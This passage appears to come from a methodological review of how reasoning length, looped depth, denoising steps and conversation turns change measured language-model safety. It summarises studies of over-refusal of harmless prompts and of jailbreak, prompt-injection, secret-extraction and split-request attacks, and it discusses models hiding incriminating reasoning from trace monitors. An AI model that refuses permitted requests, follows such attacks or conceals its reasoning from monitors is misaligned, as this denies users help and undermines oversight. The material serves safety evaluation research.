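Training also makes a large difference. Ordinary safety training, applied at the last loop, cut Ouro-1.4B's harmful compliance to 0.009 when the model ran for one loop, but the model then refused 86.5% of harmless prompts. Training at a randomly chosen loop for each example gave the same low harmful compliance and reduced refusals of harmless prompts to 58.5% at one loop and 17.6% at all four. After such training, extra loops no longer reduced harmful compliance, but they still helped the model distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. On Huginn-0125, which its developers trained with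 an average of 32 loops, safety training at random depths kept harmful compliance at or below 0.040 at every setting from 1 to 32 loops.

So the Ouro results mostly come from a model that has to answer before it reaches the depth at which it learned to refuse. They resemble the part of a budget-forcing curve where the software cuts the reasoning trace short. They can't show whether a fifth or tenth loop would make Ouro even safer.

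### Hidden depth in a commercial model

Recurrent depth became a public issue on September 1, 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model would make it reveal less of its "thinking". Hashim writes that an anonymous source identified the technique as recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"* that OpenAI applied it to only part of the architecture, and that company researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4" and did not deny that the model used recurrence.

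Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's harmful compliance rose fivefold over this seemingly small factor of two. But Azizi and colleagues ran Ouro below its training depth, while OpenAI presumably tested Astra at the depth its customers use. The more relevant worry is that someone could change the depth later. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who pointed out that Pachocki's statement was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. If a developer increased the depth between two safety tests, the budget curve might move with no change in the token counts.

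It is harder to say whether looping shortens the visible trace. Raschka argues that reusing layers does not in itself suppress written reasoning, though a model that does more in each pass may need to write less, as a larger ordinary model might. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its trace. Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI alignment researcher, attributed the decline in monitorability to more intelligent models, not to "architecture changes". Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's impression that Astra can solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head".

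Astra and Sol may do different amounts of reasoning when each generates 500 tokens. An evaluator can still plot a budget curve for each model, but should not assume that equal token counts mean equal amounts of reasoning when comparing the two.

### Denoising steps

Diffusion language models start with a response made entirely of blanks and fill it in over a series of denoising steps, rather than writing from left to right. In each step, the model predicts a token for every blank and fixes some of those predictions in place, until no blanks remain. A 128-token response could take 128 steps that fix one token each, or 32 steps that fix four. Both responses are the same length, but the model has far fewer chances to revise its predictions when it takes 32 steps.

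In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) traced what happens between the steps in two such models, LLaDA and Dream. Refusal words such as "sorry" most often became the leading candidate within the first 8% of steps. Among LLaDA's unsafe answers, 98% showed this refusal signal at some point, but the model fixed a refusal word in place in only 4.1% of them. For Dream the figures were 96% and 2%. Both models showed the signal in every safe answer and fixed a refusal word in at least 98% of them. The signal also lasted three to four times as long in safe answers as in unsafe ones.

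These figures alone don't show that losing the signal causes the harmful answer, since a more persuasive prompt could cause both. To test this, Wang and colleagues took a version of LLaDA without safety training, which gave harmful answers to 86% of requests, and placed a refusal sentence in the response before denoising began. The sentence cut that rate to 8% when placed at the start of the response and to 42% when placed three-quarters of the way through. Text fixed early in denoising therefore matters even when it comes late in the response, which can't happen in a model that writes from left to right. Fixing a single refusal word in the first few steps also helped, but for the models without safety training the benefit had largely gone after step 8.

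These experiments vary when a word becomes fixed but keep the total number of steps constant, so they don't show how safety behaviour changes with the number of steps. Using fewer steps could lock in an early refusal before it fades, or could equally lock in the beginning of a helpful answer. An evaluator would have to run the same prompts at several step counts to find out.

### Turns in a conversation

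Depth can also mean how long a conversation has gone on. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested whether three open models stay safe when a user keeps pursuing the same harmful aim. A second copy of each model played the user. They used two opening requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. The classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply.

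For short conversations, they built complete trees, ten for each model and request. The model gave two replies to the opening request, the user gave two follow-ups to each reply, and so on to depth 11, which makes 2,048 paths per tree. A complete tree to depth 101 would be impossibly large, so for long conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths per model and request. Depth counts messages from both sides after the opening request, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

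| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the fall came within the first six replies. The pattern is consistent across models, but the conversations all start from the same two requests, so even a large number of them gives little evidence of how common the pattern is.

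Salmani and Lewis found that the model's replies kept getting worse even as the classifier rated a growing share of the user's messages as safe. This is some evidence that the user did not simply become more aggressive, though a message that looks safe by itself can still pursue a harmful aim indirectly. Earlier concessions remain in the conversation and might make further ones more likely, but Salmani and Lewis caution that their results do not show accumulated context to be the sole cause. The number of turns, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies all grow together. GPT-OSS-20B also writes a trace before each reply, so the length of its reasoning may have changed too.

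Larger models may behave more safely in long conversations. OpenAI's overview describes GPT-6 Astra as more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol "across longer trajectories". This only compares the two models with each other, so both could still become less safe as a conversation goes on.

### What one kind of depth implies about another

In these studies, models became safer with more loops and less safe with more turns. These results don't conflict, and neither predicts the effect of a longer trace. Ouro's extra loops bring it up to its training depth, whereas a trace has no fixed endpoint. A long conversation and a long trace both leave a model reading much of its own earlier text, but only the conversation has someone pushing for a harmful answer at every turn. An evaluator would need to vary both loops and trace length to find out whether loops can substitute for written reasoning, for example by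 forcing traces of 300 and 3,000 tokens, each with two and four loops.

Ouro, the diffusion models and the Qwen3 models all gave harmful answers despite some indication that the request was harmful. Ouro's internal state distinguished harmful prompts after a single loop, refusal signals appeared in nearly all of the diffusion models' unsafe answers, and the Qwen3 models often labelled a request harmful before generating reasons to help. If this is typical, helping a model to detect harm in a plain request will do little for safety, and extra depth of any kind would have to make the model more likely to act on what it has already detected. That probably depends on the depths at which its developers trained it to refuse.

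## Choosing the prompts and the policy they test

A budget curve is an average over requests, so its shape depends on which requests the evaluator puts in the test. As an invented example, suppose a larger budget raises a model's refusal rate from 30% to 60% on requests whose harm is hard to spot, and lowers it from 70% to 60% on requests that come with an innocent-sounding excuse. The overall refusal rate would rise by 10 percentage points in a test with equal numbers of each, but fall by 6 points if hard-to-spot harm made up only a tenth of the test.

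A set of prompts also tests a particular policy, the rules about what the model should refuse. If the policy is unclear about a request, or the judge applies a different policy from the one the model learned, extra reasoning may not bring the model's response closer to what the judge counts as correct.

### Clear rules and ambiguous ones

Research on reasoning length and safety began largely with Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, at several levels of requested effort and measured how often attacks succeeded. An attack here is any attempt to make the model break its instructions or safety rules. They also varied the attacker's resources, such as attack length or number of attempts. They did not train the models against these attacks or tell the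 models what kind to expect.

Most of the tasks had clear-cut rules. In the arithmetic tasks, the model had to solve a problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker used to push it toward a particular wrong answer, such as 42. In a browsing task, the attacker planted instructions in a web page to make the model output a certain word. The success of such attacks is easy to check, and on the browsing task the automated grader agreed perfectly with human evaluators. When the attacker filled the marked passage with examples of the wrong behaviour, the attacker's success rate on the arithmetic tasks fell toward zero as the model reasoned more, however long the attack was. On the browsing task, the attacker's success rate reached zero in most settings.

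Some of these curves rose before they fell. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at very low levels of reasoning, probably because the model could not manage the extra step. With somewhat more reasoning, the model could follow the attacker's pattern, and with more still it stopped doing so. Harmful requests that take some work to fulfil could produce a similar bump. A model on a tiny budget may attempt the request but produce a useless answer, which many judges would not count as harmful compliance.

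The results were different for misuse requests, which Zaremba and colleagues took from StrongReject. The example-filled attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests and up to 25% of the time on reworded versions, and extra reasoning did not seem to help with the reworded ones. When they read the responses, they found that some of the supposed failures, including a general account of how academic plagiarism happens, arguably broke no rule.

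Zaremba and colleagues also let an automated attacker rewrite each request freely, up to 25 times. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. They attribute its success to a mismatch between the grader and OpenAI's policy. The grader compared each response with the original harmful request, but the model had received only the rewritten one. In one case, a request for help with concealing a dangerous plan had become a general question about privacy tools. A good answer would still help somewhat with the original aim, but the policy allows it, so a model that reasoned for longer would be right to keep answering.

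This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results and rests on a reading of sample responses. Some of the successes may have been real violations that extra reasoning failed to prevent. Grading all the responses against OpenAI's own policy would show how many.

Another test from the paper gives the explanation some support. Zaremba and colleagues selected 60 StrongReject questions that did violate OpenAI's policies, combined each with 35 known ways of getting around safeguards, and scored the worst tenth of the responses. Safety rose almost steadily with reasoning, whereas the curve for similar questions in the other test was flat. But ambiguity may not account for the whole difference, because this test used fixed attacks and the other used an automated attacker that could adapt.

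Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge. More time can help a judge apply a law correctly, but it can't fill a gap in the law. On this view, reasoning should help most when the model knows the relevant rule but has difficulty applying it to an unfamiliar case. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models, as long as the attacker could not see the reasoning trace.

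### Forty people and five levels of effort

Zaremba and colleagues also had forty people try to make o1-preview break OpenAI's rules on erotic, illicit, extremist and self-harm content, at five levels of reasoning. The participants did not know which level they were attacking, and the order was random. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tried every prompt at the other four levels, so they tested each level on 80 prompts that had worked at another level.

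| Level of reasoning | Transferred prompts that succeeded, out of 80 | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 29 (36%) | 11.0 |
| 2 | 24 (30%) | 16.8 |
| 3 | 17 (21%) | 15.6 |
| 4 | 16 (20%) | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 15 (19%) | 22.6 |

Expert judges assessed responses against OpenAI's own policies, so the mismatch that affected the automated test should be much smaller here. Results were better on both measures with more reasoning, which suggests that it can help with realistic policies as well as artificial rules.

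However, the sample is small. The drop from 36% to 19% is from 29 prompts to 15. If the two levels had been tested on independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 4 to 31 points, so an effect is likely but could be minor or very large. Levels 3, 4 and 5 differ by only one prompt at each step, which is not evidence of a real difference.

Each average in the other column is based on 20 successes. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, the standard errors would be about 2 attempts at level 1 and 5 at level 5, and the gap between those levels would be roughly two standard errors. Levels 2 to 4 are indistinguishable. The table therefore supports the claim that the lowest level is the weakest, but it doesn't support any particular shape for the curve above that level.

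The transfer test also has a built-in bias, because levels 1 and 5 were each tested on the prompts that had worked against the other. If prompts that work against level 5, the most careful setting, tend to be stronger in general, then level 1 had the harder test, and some of the 17-point gap comes from the prompts. Comparing the two levels only on the 60 prompts found at levels 2, 3 and 4, which were used to test both, would remove this bias.

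All these results compare average attack success across effort levels. Within a level, attacks succeeded more often when the trace was unusually long, but what caused this is a separate question.

### Harm that the model has to piece together

The largest reported benefit of reasoning comes from a test in which no single passage states the harmful request. In *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split each of 100 harmful requests into two, three or four pieces and scattered them through old books. They then asked the model, in a neutral question, to put the information together. They ran OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort.

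| Effort | Reasoning tokens (mean) | Safe responses, all lengths | Safe, no surrounding text | Safe, 64,000 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 50 | 27.0% | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 220 | 64.6% | 91% | 40% |
| High | 599 | 80.4% | 92% | 63% |

The figure of 50 tokens follows from the gain per token that Fu and colleagues report. Going from low to medium effort added 37.6 points and about 170 tokens, and going from medium to high added 15.8 points and 379 tokens. The gain per token shrank fivefold, but the gain per doubling of the trace shrank only from about 18 points to 11.

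To refuse such a request, the model has to find the pieces, combine them, notice that the result is harmful, and apply its policy. The model seemed able to do the first two steps. When Fu and colleagues gave GPT-oss-120b harmless tasks split up in the same way, it assembled 95% to 100% of them correctly, even in the longest documents. When it failed to refuse, it had often assembled and described the harmful procedure without considering what it was for. With more reasoning effort, it more often named the harmful aim in its trace and refused.

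Fu and colleagues print three traces from a smaller model, GPT-oss-20b, for one request about attacking software. The low-effort trace is a couple of lines that plan the answer. The medium-effort trace goes over the model's policy but treats the answer as acceptable if it presents the material as educational. The high-effort trace includes a similar justification, followed by further reasoning about the policy and the conclusion that the model must refuse.

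Openly harmful requests need none of this work, because the model can recognise the harm as it reads them. When Fu and colleagues placed the whole request in the document, GPT-oss-120b gave safe responses 98% to 100% of the time at its default effort, which left almost no failures for longer reasoning to prevent. Requests that state the harmful aim but supply a pretext fall between these cases. Many of the WildJailbreak prompts in the earlier Qwen3 comparison are of this kind, and thinking made the models less safe in that comparison.

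The prompts may not explain the whole contrast, because the models differ too. OpenAI trained the GPT-oss models to reason about safety policies in their traces, so they can use extra tokens for that reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes more generally that extra reasoning protects a model more when its training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. The paper's experiments include attacks on models that read images, so applying the idea to refusals is still a conjecture. Running the Qwen3 models on the split-up requests, and GPT-oss on WildJailbreak, would help separate the effects of the prompts and the training.

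The table also uses a lenient definition of safe. The judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and Fu and colleagues counted only a 5 as unsafe. A 4 means the response contains explicitly prohibited content but does not directly fulfil the request. The medium-effort response in the example above got a 4, so it counts as safe. Some of the rise in the safe percentage from low to medium effort could therefore come from responses that changed from full help to partial help.

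The source of the requests also affects the results. Fu and colleagues took their original 100 requests from the AdvBench collection, then repeated the test at default effort with 100 from HarmBench. In the longest documents, GPT-oss-120b responded safely 37% to 44% of the time with AdvBench requests, depending on how many pieces there were, and 68% to 71% of the time with HarmBench requests. That gap is as large as many of the budget effects evaluators are trying to measure, so all points on a curve need to come from the same requests.

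### Prompts that leave no room for change

A test is saturated when the score is already so close to one end of the scale that the test can't show an improvement, as in xAI's results for Grok 4.20. A flat curve at the top of the scale is still evidence that longer reasoning does little harm on those prompts, because the score had plenty of room to fall. But it can't show whether longer reasoning would help on harder prompts.

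Partial saturation is harder to notice. Suppose 80 of 100 prompts are so blunt that the model always declines them, and on the other 20 a larger budget raises the refusal rate from 40% to 70%. The overall rate rises only from 88% to 94%. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a widely used suite of safety tests, warns that averaging over datasets and items can hide such saturation. It also found strong evidence that HarmBench, one of the suite's datasets, measures more than one attribute. An evaluator can plot separate curves for blunt, disguised and ambiguous requests to show which refusal rates change with budget.

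Saturation can also come from the scoring method. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) examined the ForbiddenQuestions test, whose own scoring method labelled 97.4% of responses unsafe. Scoring methods from four other tests gave unsafe rates of about 12% to 45% on the same prompts. Harder or easier prompts would not have fixed this, because the original method labelled almost any answer unsafe.

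A filter outside the model can have the same effect. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect safety scores, but only because the developers' software blocked every prompt before it reached the model. A budget curve for either model would have been flat, and the model would not have reasoned at any budget. Checking whether the model produced any reasoning tokens would reveal this.

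Tests also tend to saturate with age, as developers train models to resist familiar prompts. When Naphade and colleagues rewrote the prompts of a 2024 test, average safety on the English versions fell by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.20, while the scores of the two models behind filters did not change. An old test can therefore make some models look safer than they are and make the effect of a larger budget harder to detect.

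One remedy is to run a pilot and keep the prompts on which the model is inconsistent, because its refusal rate on those prompts can either rise or fall. Yamaguchi and colleagues did something similar to study how reasoning traces influence refusals. They selected prompts for which different traces led to different outcomes, while repeated answers from the same trace nearly always agreed.

A curve measured on contested prompts will exaggerate the effect of reasoning on requests in general. The pilot should cover both ends of the budget range, because a pilot run only at high effort would miss requests that the model always declines at that level but sometimes helps with at low effort. The evaluator should also draw new responses for the main test, because some prompts will have looked inconsistent in the pilot only by chance.

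### Harmless prompts at every budget

A model's refusal rate can rise with generation budget or reasoning depth because the model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it has become more likely to refuse any request. The test set must include harmless prompts to show which explanation is correct.

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) shows that including harmless prompts can greatly change how a model ranks. It tested models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that resemble them. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini refused 96% of the harmful requests and 49% of the harmless ones. GPT-4.1 Mini, which doesn't write a reasoning trace, refused fewer harmful requests (90%) but only about 7% of the harmless ones. Of 17 models, o4-mini ranked third by refusal of harmful requests but sixteenth by the gap between its two refusal rates.

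Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make uncertain judgements, offers a more formal way to separate the two explanations. Imagine that the model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests get higher scores on average, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. If $H$ is the refusal rate and $F$ the over-refusal rate, then

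$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right],$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a distance in standard deviations. The first quantity, $d'$, is the distance between the two distributions and measures discrimination. The second, $c$, is the position of the threshold, and a lower value means a greater readiness to refuse.

In the invented example below, a model's budget increases from small to large, and its refusal rate on harmful requests rises by 10 points in both possible outcomes.

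| | Small budget | Large budget, outcome A | Large budget, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Harmless requests refused | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Refusal gap | 70 points | 70 points | 80 points |
| Discrimination, $d'$ | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.56 |
| Threshold, $c$ | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0.00 |

In outcome A, refusals have risen by 10 points on both kinds of prompt. The gap and $d'$ are unchanged and the threshold has dropped, so the model has become more cautious without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Instructing it to refuse more readily might have had the same effect without any extra reasoning. In outcome B, the model refuses more harmful requests but no more harmless ones, so its discrimination has improved. An evaluator who ran only harmful prompts could not distinguish the two outcomes.

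The trade-off in outcome A depends on how common harmful requests are. If nine in ten of the suspicious-looking requests a model receives are harmless, then for every 1,000 such requests, the model with the larger budget declines 10 more harmful ones and 90 more harmless ones. A developer might accept that for requests about weapons capable of mass killing, but it would probably be a bad trade for questions about medication.

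The two measures can give different results. If refusals rise from 50% to 60% on harmful prompts and from 5% to 15% on harmless ones, the gap stays at 45 points but $d'$ falls from 1.64 to 1.29, because tripling a low error rate is a large shift under the bell-curve assumption. That assumption may not hold for a language model, so it is best to report both refusal rates alongside any score that combines them.

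In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied this method to 13 models under different system prompts. Every model had a lower threshold for refusing when the prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering. The effect on discrimination was smaller and varied between models. Reasoning budgets may work differently, since extra tokens give a model room to analyse a request and an instruction to refuse does not. But the result shows that a change in refusals can come mostly from the threshold, so a refusal rate that rises with budget does not by itself establish better judgement.

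The harmless prompts have to run at every budget, because measuring over-refusal only at the default setting would miss an increase in caution at other budgets. They also need to be difficult, because a model will answer questions about cooking or train times at every budget even if its caution changes. They should have the same form as the harmful prompts. If a test scatters harmful requests through long documents, it needs harmless requests scattered through long documents too. Otherwise, a model that began refusing every such document would appear to have learned to recognise harm.

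## Scoring the answer or scoring the reasoning

A judge can score the model's answer, its thinking trace, or both, and this choice can change whether measured safety rises or falls as the generation budget grows. The clearest example is *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, in which Wu and colleagues scored answers and traces separately over the same range of budgets.

### Same budgets, opposite slopes

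Wu and colleagues tested twelve open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models, QwQ-32B and several models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used budget forcing to set trace lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. The penalty could matter in long traces, because a model that has decided to refuse can't easily keep restating the decision in the same words.

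The models faced three tasks:

- **Injected instructions (500 prompts).** The model has to carry out a main task, such as interpreting a statute, on a passage that also contains an unrelated question, such as what books are made of. It passes if it ignores the question.
- **Secret extraction (570 prompts).** The model's instructions contain a passcode, and the user tries to get it. The model passes if it doesn't reveal the exact passcode.
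- **Harmful requests (450 prompts).** The model receives a request from one of 45 categories of harm and passes if it refuses. GPT-4o-mini acted as judge, and the paper reports no check of its labels against human ones.

The table shows how the pass rate changed between the smallest and largest budgets. The two columns mostly cover different models, so only the direction of change is comparable.

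| Task | Answer scored | Trace scored |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | QwQ-32B: about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B: about 90% to below 20% |
| Secret extraction | QwQ-32B: about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B: down about 60 points |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B: stays around 70% | Down 20 to 40 points across models |

When only the answer was scored, more reasoning helped on the first two tasks and made little difference to harmful requests. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to their prompts, which explicitly told the model to ignore instructions in the passage or to keep the passcode secret. The harmful requests came with no such rule, and Wu and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps less there because the requests are ambiguous. This matches the earlier OpenAI results on clear and ambiguous rules.

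The flat curve for harmful requests is good evidence against a large effect but not against a small one. With 450 prompts and one response to each, a refusal rate of 70% has a standard error of about two points, so a real change of four or five points between two budgets could easily go unnoticed. The test also had no harmless requests, so it can't show whether over-refusal changed.

### The argument from accumulating risk

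Wu and colleagues predict the decline in the trace scores with a more general version of the earlier arithmetic, in which every stretch of reasoning adds a little risk. Call a token bad if it gives away the secret or breaks the policy. Let $p_i$ be the probability that token $i$ is bad, given the prompt and a trace with no bad tokens so far. The chance that all $L$ tokens are clean is the product of the terms $(1-p_i)$. If no $p_i$ is ever lower than some fixed $p$, that product is at most $(1-p)^L$, so

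$$P(\text{at least one bad token in } L) \;\ge\; 1-(1-p)^L.$$

Unlike the earlier arithmetic, this doesn't require the tokens to be independent, but each token's risk must never fall below $p$, whatever came before it in the trace. The middle column of this table uses $p = 0.0001$, or one bad token in 10,000. In the right-hand column, the first 100 tokens carry the same 1% risk, but each further 100 tokens carry half the risk of the previous 100.

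| Length of trace | Constant risk per token | Risk halves every 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 16,000 tokens | 80% | 2.0% |

Both columns rise at first, and neither can ever fall. A trace that contains a bad token at position 80 still contains it at position 16,000, so a score based on whether the trace *ever* contains something bad can never improve as the trace grows. The chance that a trace contains any given word, harmful or not, also rises with length. The downward slope of a trace-scored curve is therefore not evidence that the model's disposition changes as it reasons, though the size and shape of the decline could be.

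The size depends on $p$, the lowest risk at any token, which may be tiny. Ordinary sampling gives most tokens some chance of being picked, but if $p$ is one in ten million, the formula guarantees only a 0.16% chance of a bad token within 16,000 tokens.

The results for R1-Qwen-14B don't seem to fit a constant risk per token either. About 10% of its traces failed the injection test at 100 tokens. If the risk per token had stayed at that level, fewer than one trace in ten million would have been clean at 16,000. The paper gives the share of clean traces as below 20%, which suggests a figure in the teens rather than near zero. A single value of $p$ would then describe the results poorly, because either the risk falls as a trace goes on, or some prompts carry far less risk than others and make up most of the traces that stay clean.

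Other experiments suggest that much of the risk comes early. Ri and colleagues cut traces at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their natural length and sampled eight answers from each piece. Answers that continued the same piece already largely agreed on whether to refuse at the 20% cut. If a trace has settled on refusing by then, the remaining four-fifths should carry less risk than the first fifth. (This measures the decision in the answer, though, and a model can write out harmful details in its trace and still refuse.)

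Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, measured leakage at several reasoning budgets. They put invented personal details in the prompt, told the model not to repeat them, then asked for them, and counted a leak if a detail reappeared in the trace or the answer. Leakage jumped when they raised the reasoning limit from zero to 138 tokens, then levelled off for most models up to 1,035 tokens. If the risk per token were constant, a leak rate of 50% at 138 tokens would have reached 99% at 1,035.

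This plateau is weaker evidence than it looks. Mixtral and Qwen3 leaked more than 90% of the time, which left little room for a further rise. The budgets were also upper limits, so some models may have stopped writing well before reaching the larger limits. OpenAI's o3 was an exception. Its leakage rose from almost none at 138 tokens to 53% at 1,035, and Ahrend and colleagues attributed this to small budgets cutting responses short.

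### Who can read the trace

Wu and colleagues caution that a worse trace score does not necessarily mean a greater practical risk. Someone who plants an instruction in a document usually wants to change the model's output, so it matters little if the model considers the instruction in its trace and then ignores it. But a passcode is exposed to anyone who can read the trace as soon as it appears there. With harmful requests, a visible trace could give the user detailed instructions even if the answer is a refusal.

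An evaluator should therefore score whatever the people in question can see. This is mainly the answer for a product that hides its traces, and both the answer and the trace for an open model that anyone can run. But a hidden trace can still cause harm. Some models can call outside tools while they reason, and a tool call has its effect whether or not anyone reads the trace. In a simulation of this, the share of planted instructions that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87% as the budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. People can also sometimes extract hidden traces. Participants in a public competition did so at least ten times for each of two OpenAI models, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

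Thinking can look good or bad for safety depending on whether a test scores only the answer or also the reasoning. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, tested whether models keep other people's records confidential. Qwen3-8B leaked protected information in 55% of its answers with thinking off and 42% with thinking on. But with thinking on, another 23% of responses leaked the information only in the reasoning trace, so 65% leaked it in the answer, the trace or both. Turning thinking on therefore helps customers who see only the answers but leaves those whose software logs or displays the traces worse off.

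Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, found the same split as budgets grew. They gave models a user's profile, and the models had to decide which details were appropriate to share in each situation. As budget forcing lengthened the traces of three models from 175 to 1,050 tokens, answers became more private by 9.85 points on average, while traces used private data 12.35 points more often. The rise in the traces is partly automatic, because a trace counts as using private data if any appears even once, and a longer trace has more chances to include some. Two of the three models also shared fewer of the details they should have shared, by 7.8 and 3.5 points, so some of the improvement in answers came from a general reluctance to share, which is a form of over-refusal.

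Even when the two scores agree on the overall rate, they may be picking out different failures. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reviewed 4,000 pairs of traces and answers for private information:

| | Answer leaked | Answer did not leak |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace leaked** | 2,855 | 440 |
| **Trace did not leak** | 402 | 303 |

The leak rate is 82% for traces and 81% for answers, which makes them look interchangeable. Yet they disagree on 842 pairs, or 21%.

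Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, call an unsafe trace with a safe answer a "leak" and a safe trace with an unsafe answer an "escape". They scored traces and answers from 15 models on the same scale of 1 to 5, using about 41,000 prompts per model. Traces scored worse than answers on average for every model, but the largest gap was only 0.028 points, because most responses contained little or no harm. Averages hide rare severe cases, so they also counted the responses that scored 4 or more on at least one of their twenty safety principles.

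Because of escapes, a trace score can't replace an answer score. In Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, three language-model judges read traces from seven models and predicted whether each answer would be harmful. On a measure where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the judges scored between 66 and 88, depending on the judge and the model.

### Discussing harm and supplying it

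Good reasoning about a harmful request usually has to mention the harm. One trace might identify a request as an attempt to make a weapon, explain why that is dangerous, and end in a refusal. Another might list the materials and steps before refusing. A reader could learn something dangerous only from the second trace, but a judge that reacts to the topic might flag both. If longer traces discuss the danger more thoroughly, the judge's scores would show safety falling with budget even if no trace contained information that would help someone cause harm.

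Context can change the meaning of a single sentence. Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, sorted 56,931 sentences from 1,018 harmful or partly harmful traces into 16 categories. They label a remark that an activity is illegal as "risk acknowledgement" if a refusal follows, and as "performative safety" if harmful help follows. The labelling model therefore saw the whole trace, with the sentence highlighted. This is a problem for budget forcing, because a trace that ends just after the warning may lack the text needed to choose between the labels.

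In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) built their scoring around this distinction. They gave 1,128 harmful queries to 19 reasoning models, then had GPT-4o split each trace into chunks, the smallest pieces of text that each make up one step of reasoning. Each chunk receives one of six labels, depending on what the model is doing: guessing at the user's intent, noting that the request breaks a rule, providing harmful content, turning the request into a safe one, citing an outside source, or anything else. Harmful content keeps its label even if the model calls it hypothetical or educational.

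The labels give two scores. Risk Density is the share of the trace's tokens in chunks of harmful content, so a 120-token trace with 12 such tokens scores 0.1. Defense Density is the share in chunks that note a violation or steer towards something safe. A trace that discusses harm at length but supplies none would score high on Defense Density and zero on Risk Density. Among the Qwen3 models, Risk Density was 23% for the smallest, under 2% for the 32B model and about 17% for the 235B model.

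The labels are fairly reliable. In a comparison with 35 human annotators, GPT-4o chose the same chunk label 89% of the time. On a separate set of 200 traces labelled by three experts, its chance-corrected agreement with them was 0.845, where 1 is perfect. These figures cover all the traces together, and Gao and colleagues don't report whether agreement was lower on long ones.

They also conclude that the risk in unsafe traces concentrates near the end. This is harder to accept because they infer it from correlations between summary scores across the 19 models. Plotting the share of harmful chunks at each position in the trace would test it directly. A late concentration of risk could still fit with the finding that whether a model refuses is settled early. The first few sentences might determine that the model will help, even if the details come much later.

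SafeRBench also compared the answers of Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Thinking made the smallest and largest models riskier and the mid-sized ones safer. The result for the mid-sized models is the opposite of the result in the earlier WildJailbreak comparison. The two tests used different prompts and judges, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

### Scores that need not rise with length

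A density avoids the built-in rise of an "ever contains" score, but it can fall as a trace gets longer even though the harmful content is still there. Suppose a trace contains 200 tokens of harmful instructions in its first 1,000 tokens, followed by 3,000 tokens of harmless repetition. Its Risk Density falls from 20% to 5%, yet a reader can still find every instruction. Ahrend and colleagues' leakage density, which divides leaked tokens by all output tokens, has the same weakness. This is a practical concern with budget forcing because prolonged traces tend to be repetitive.

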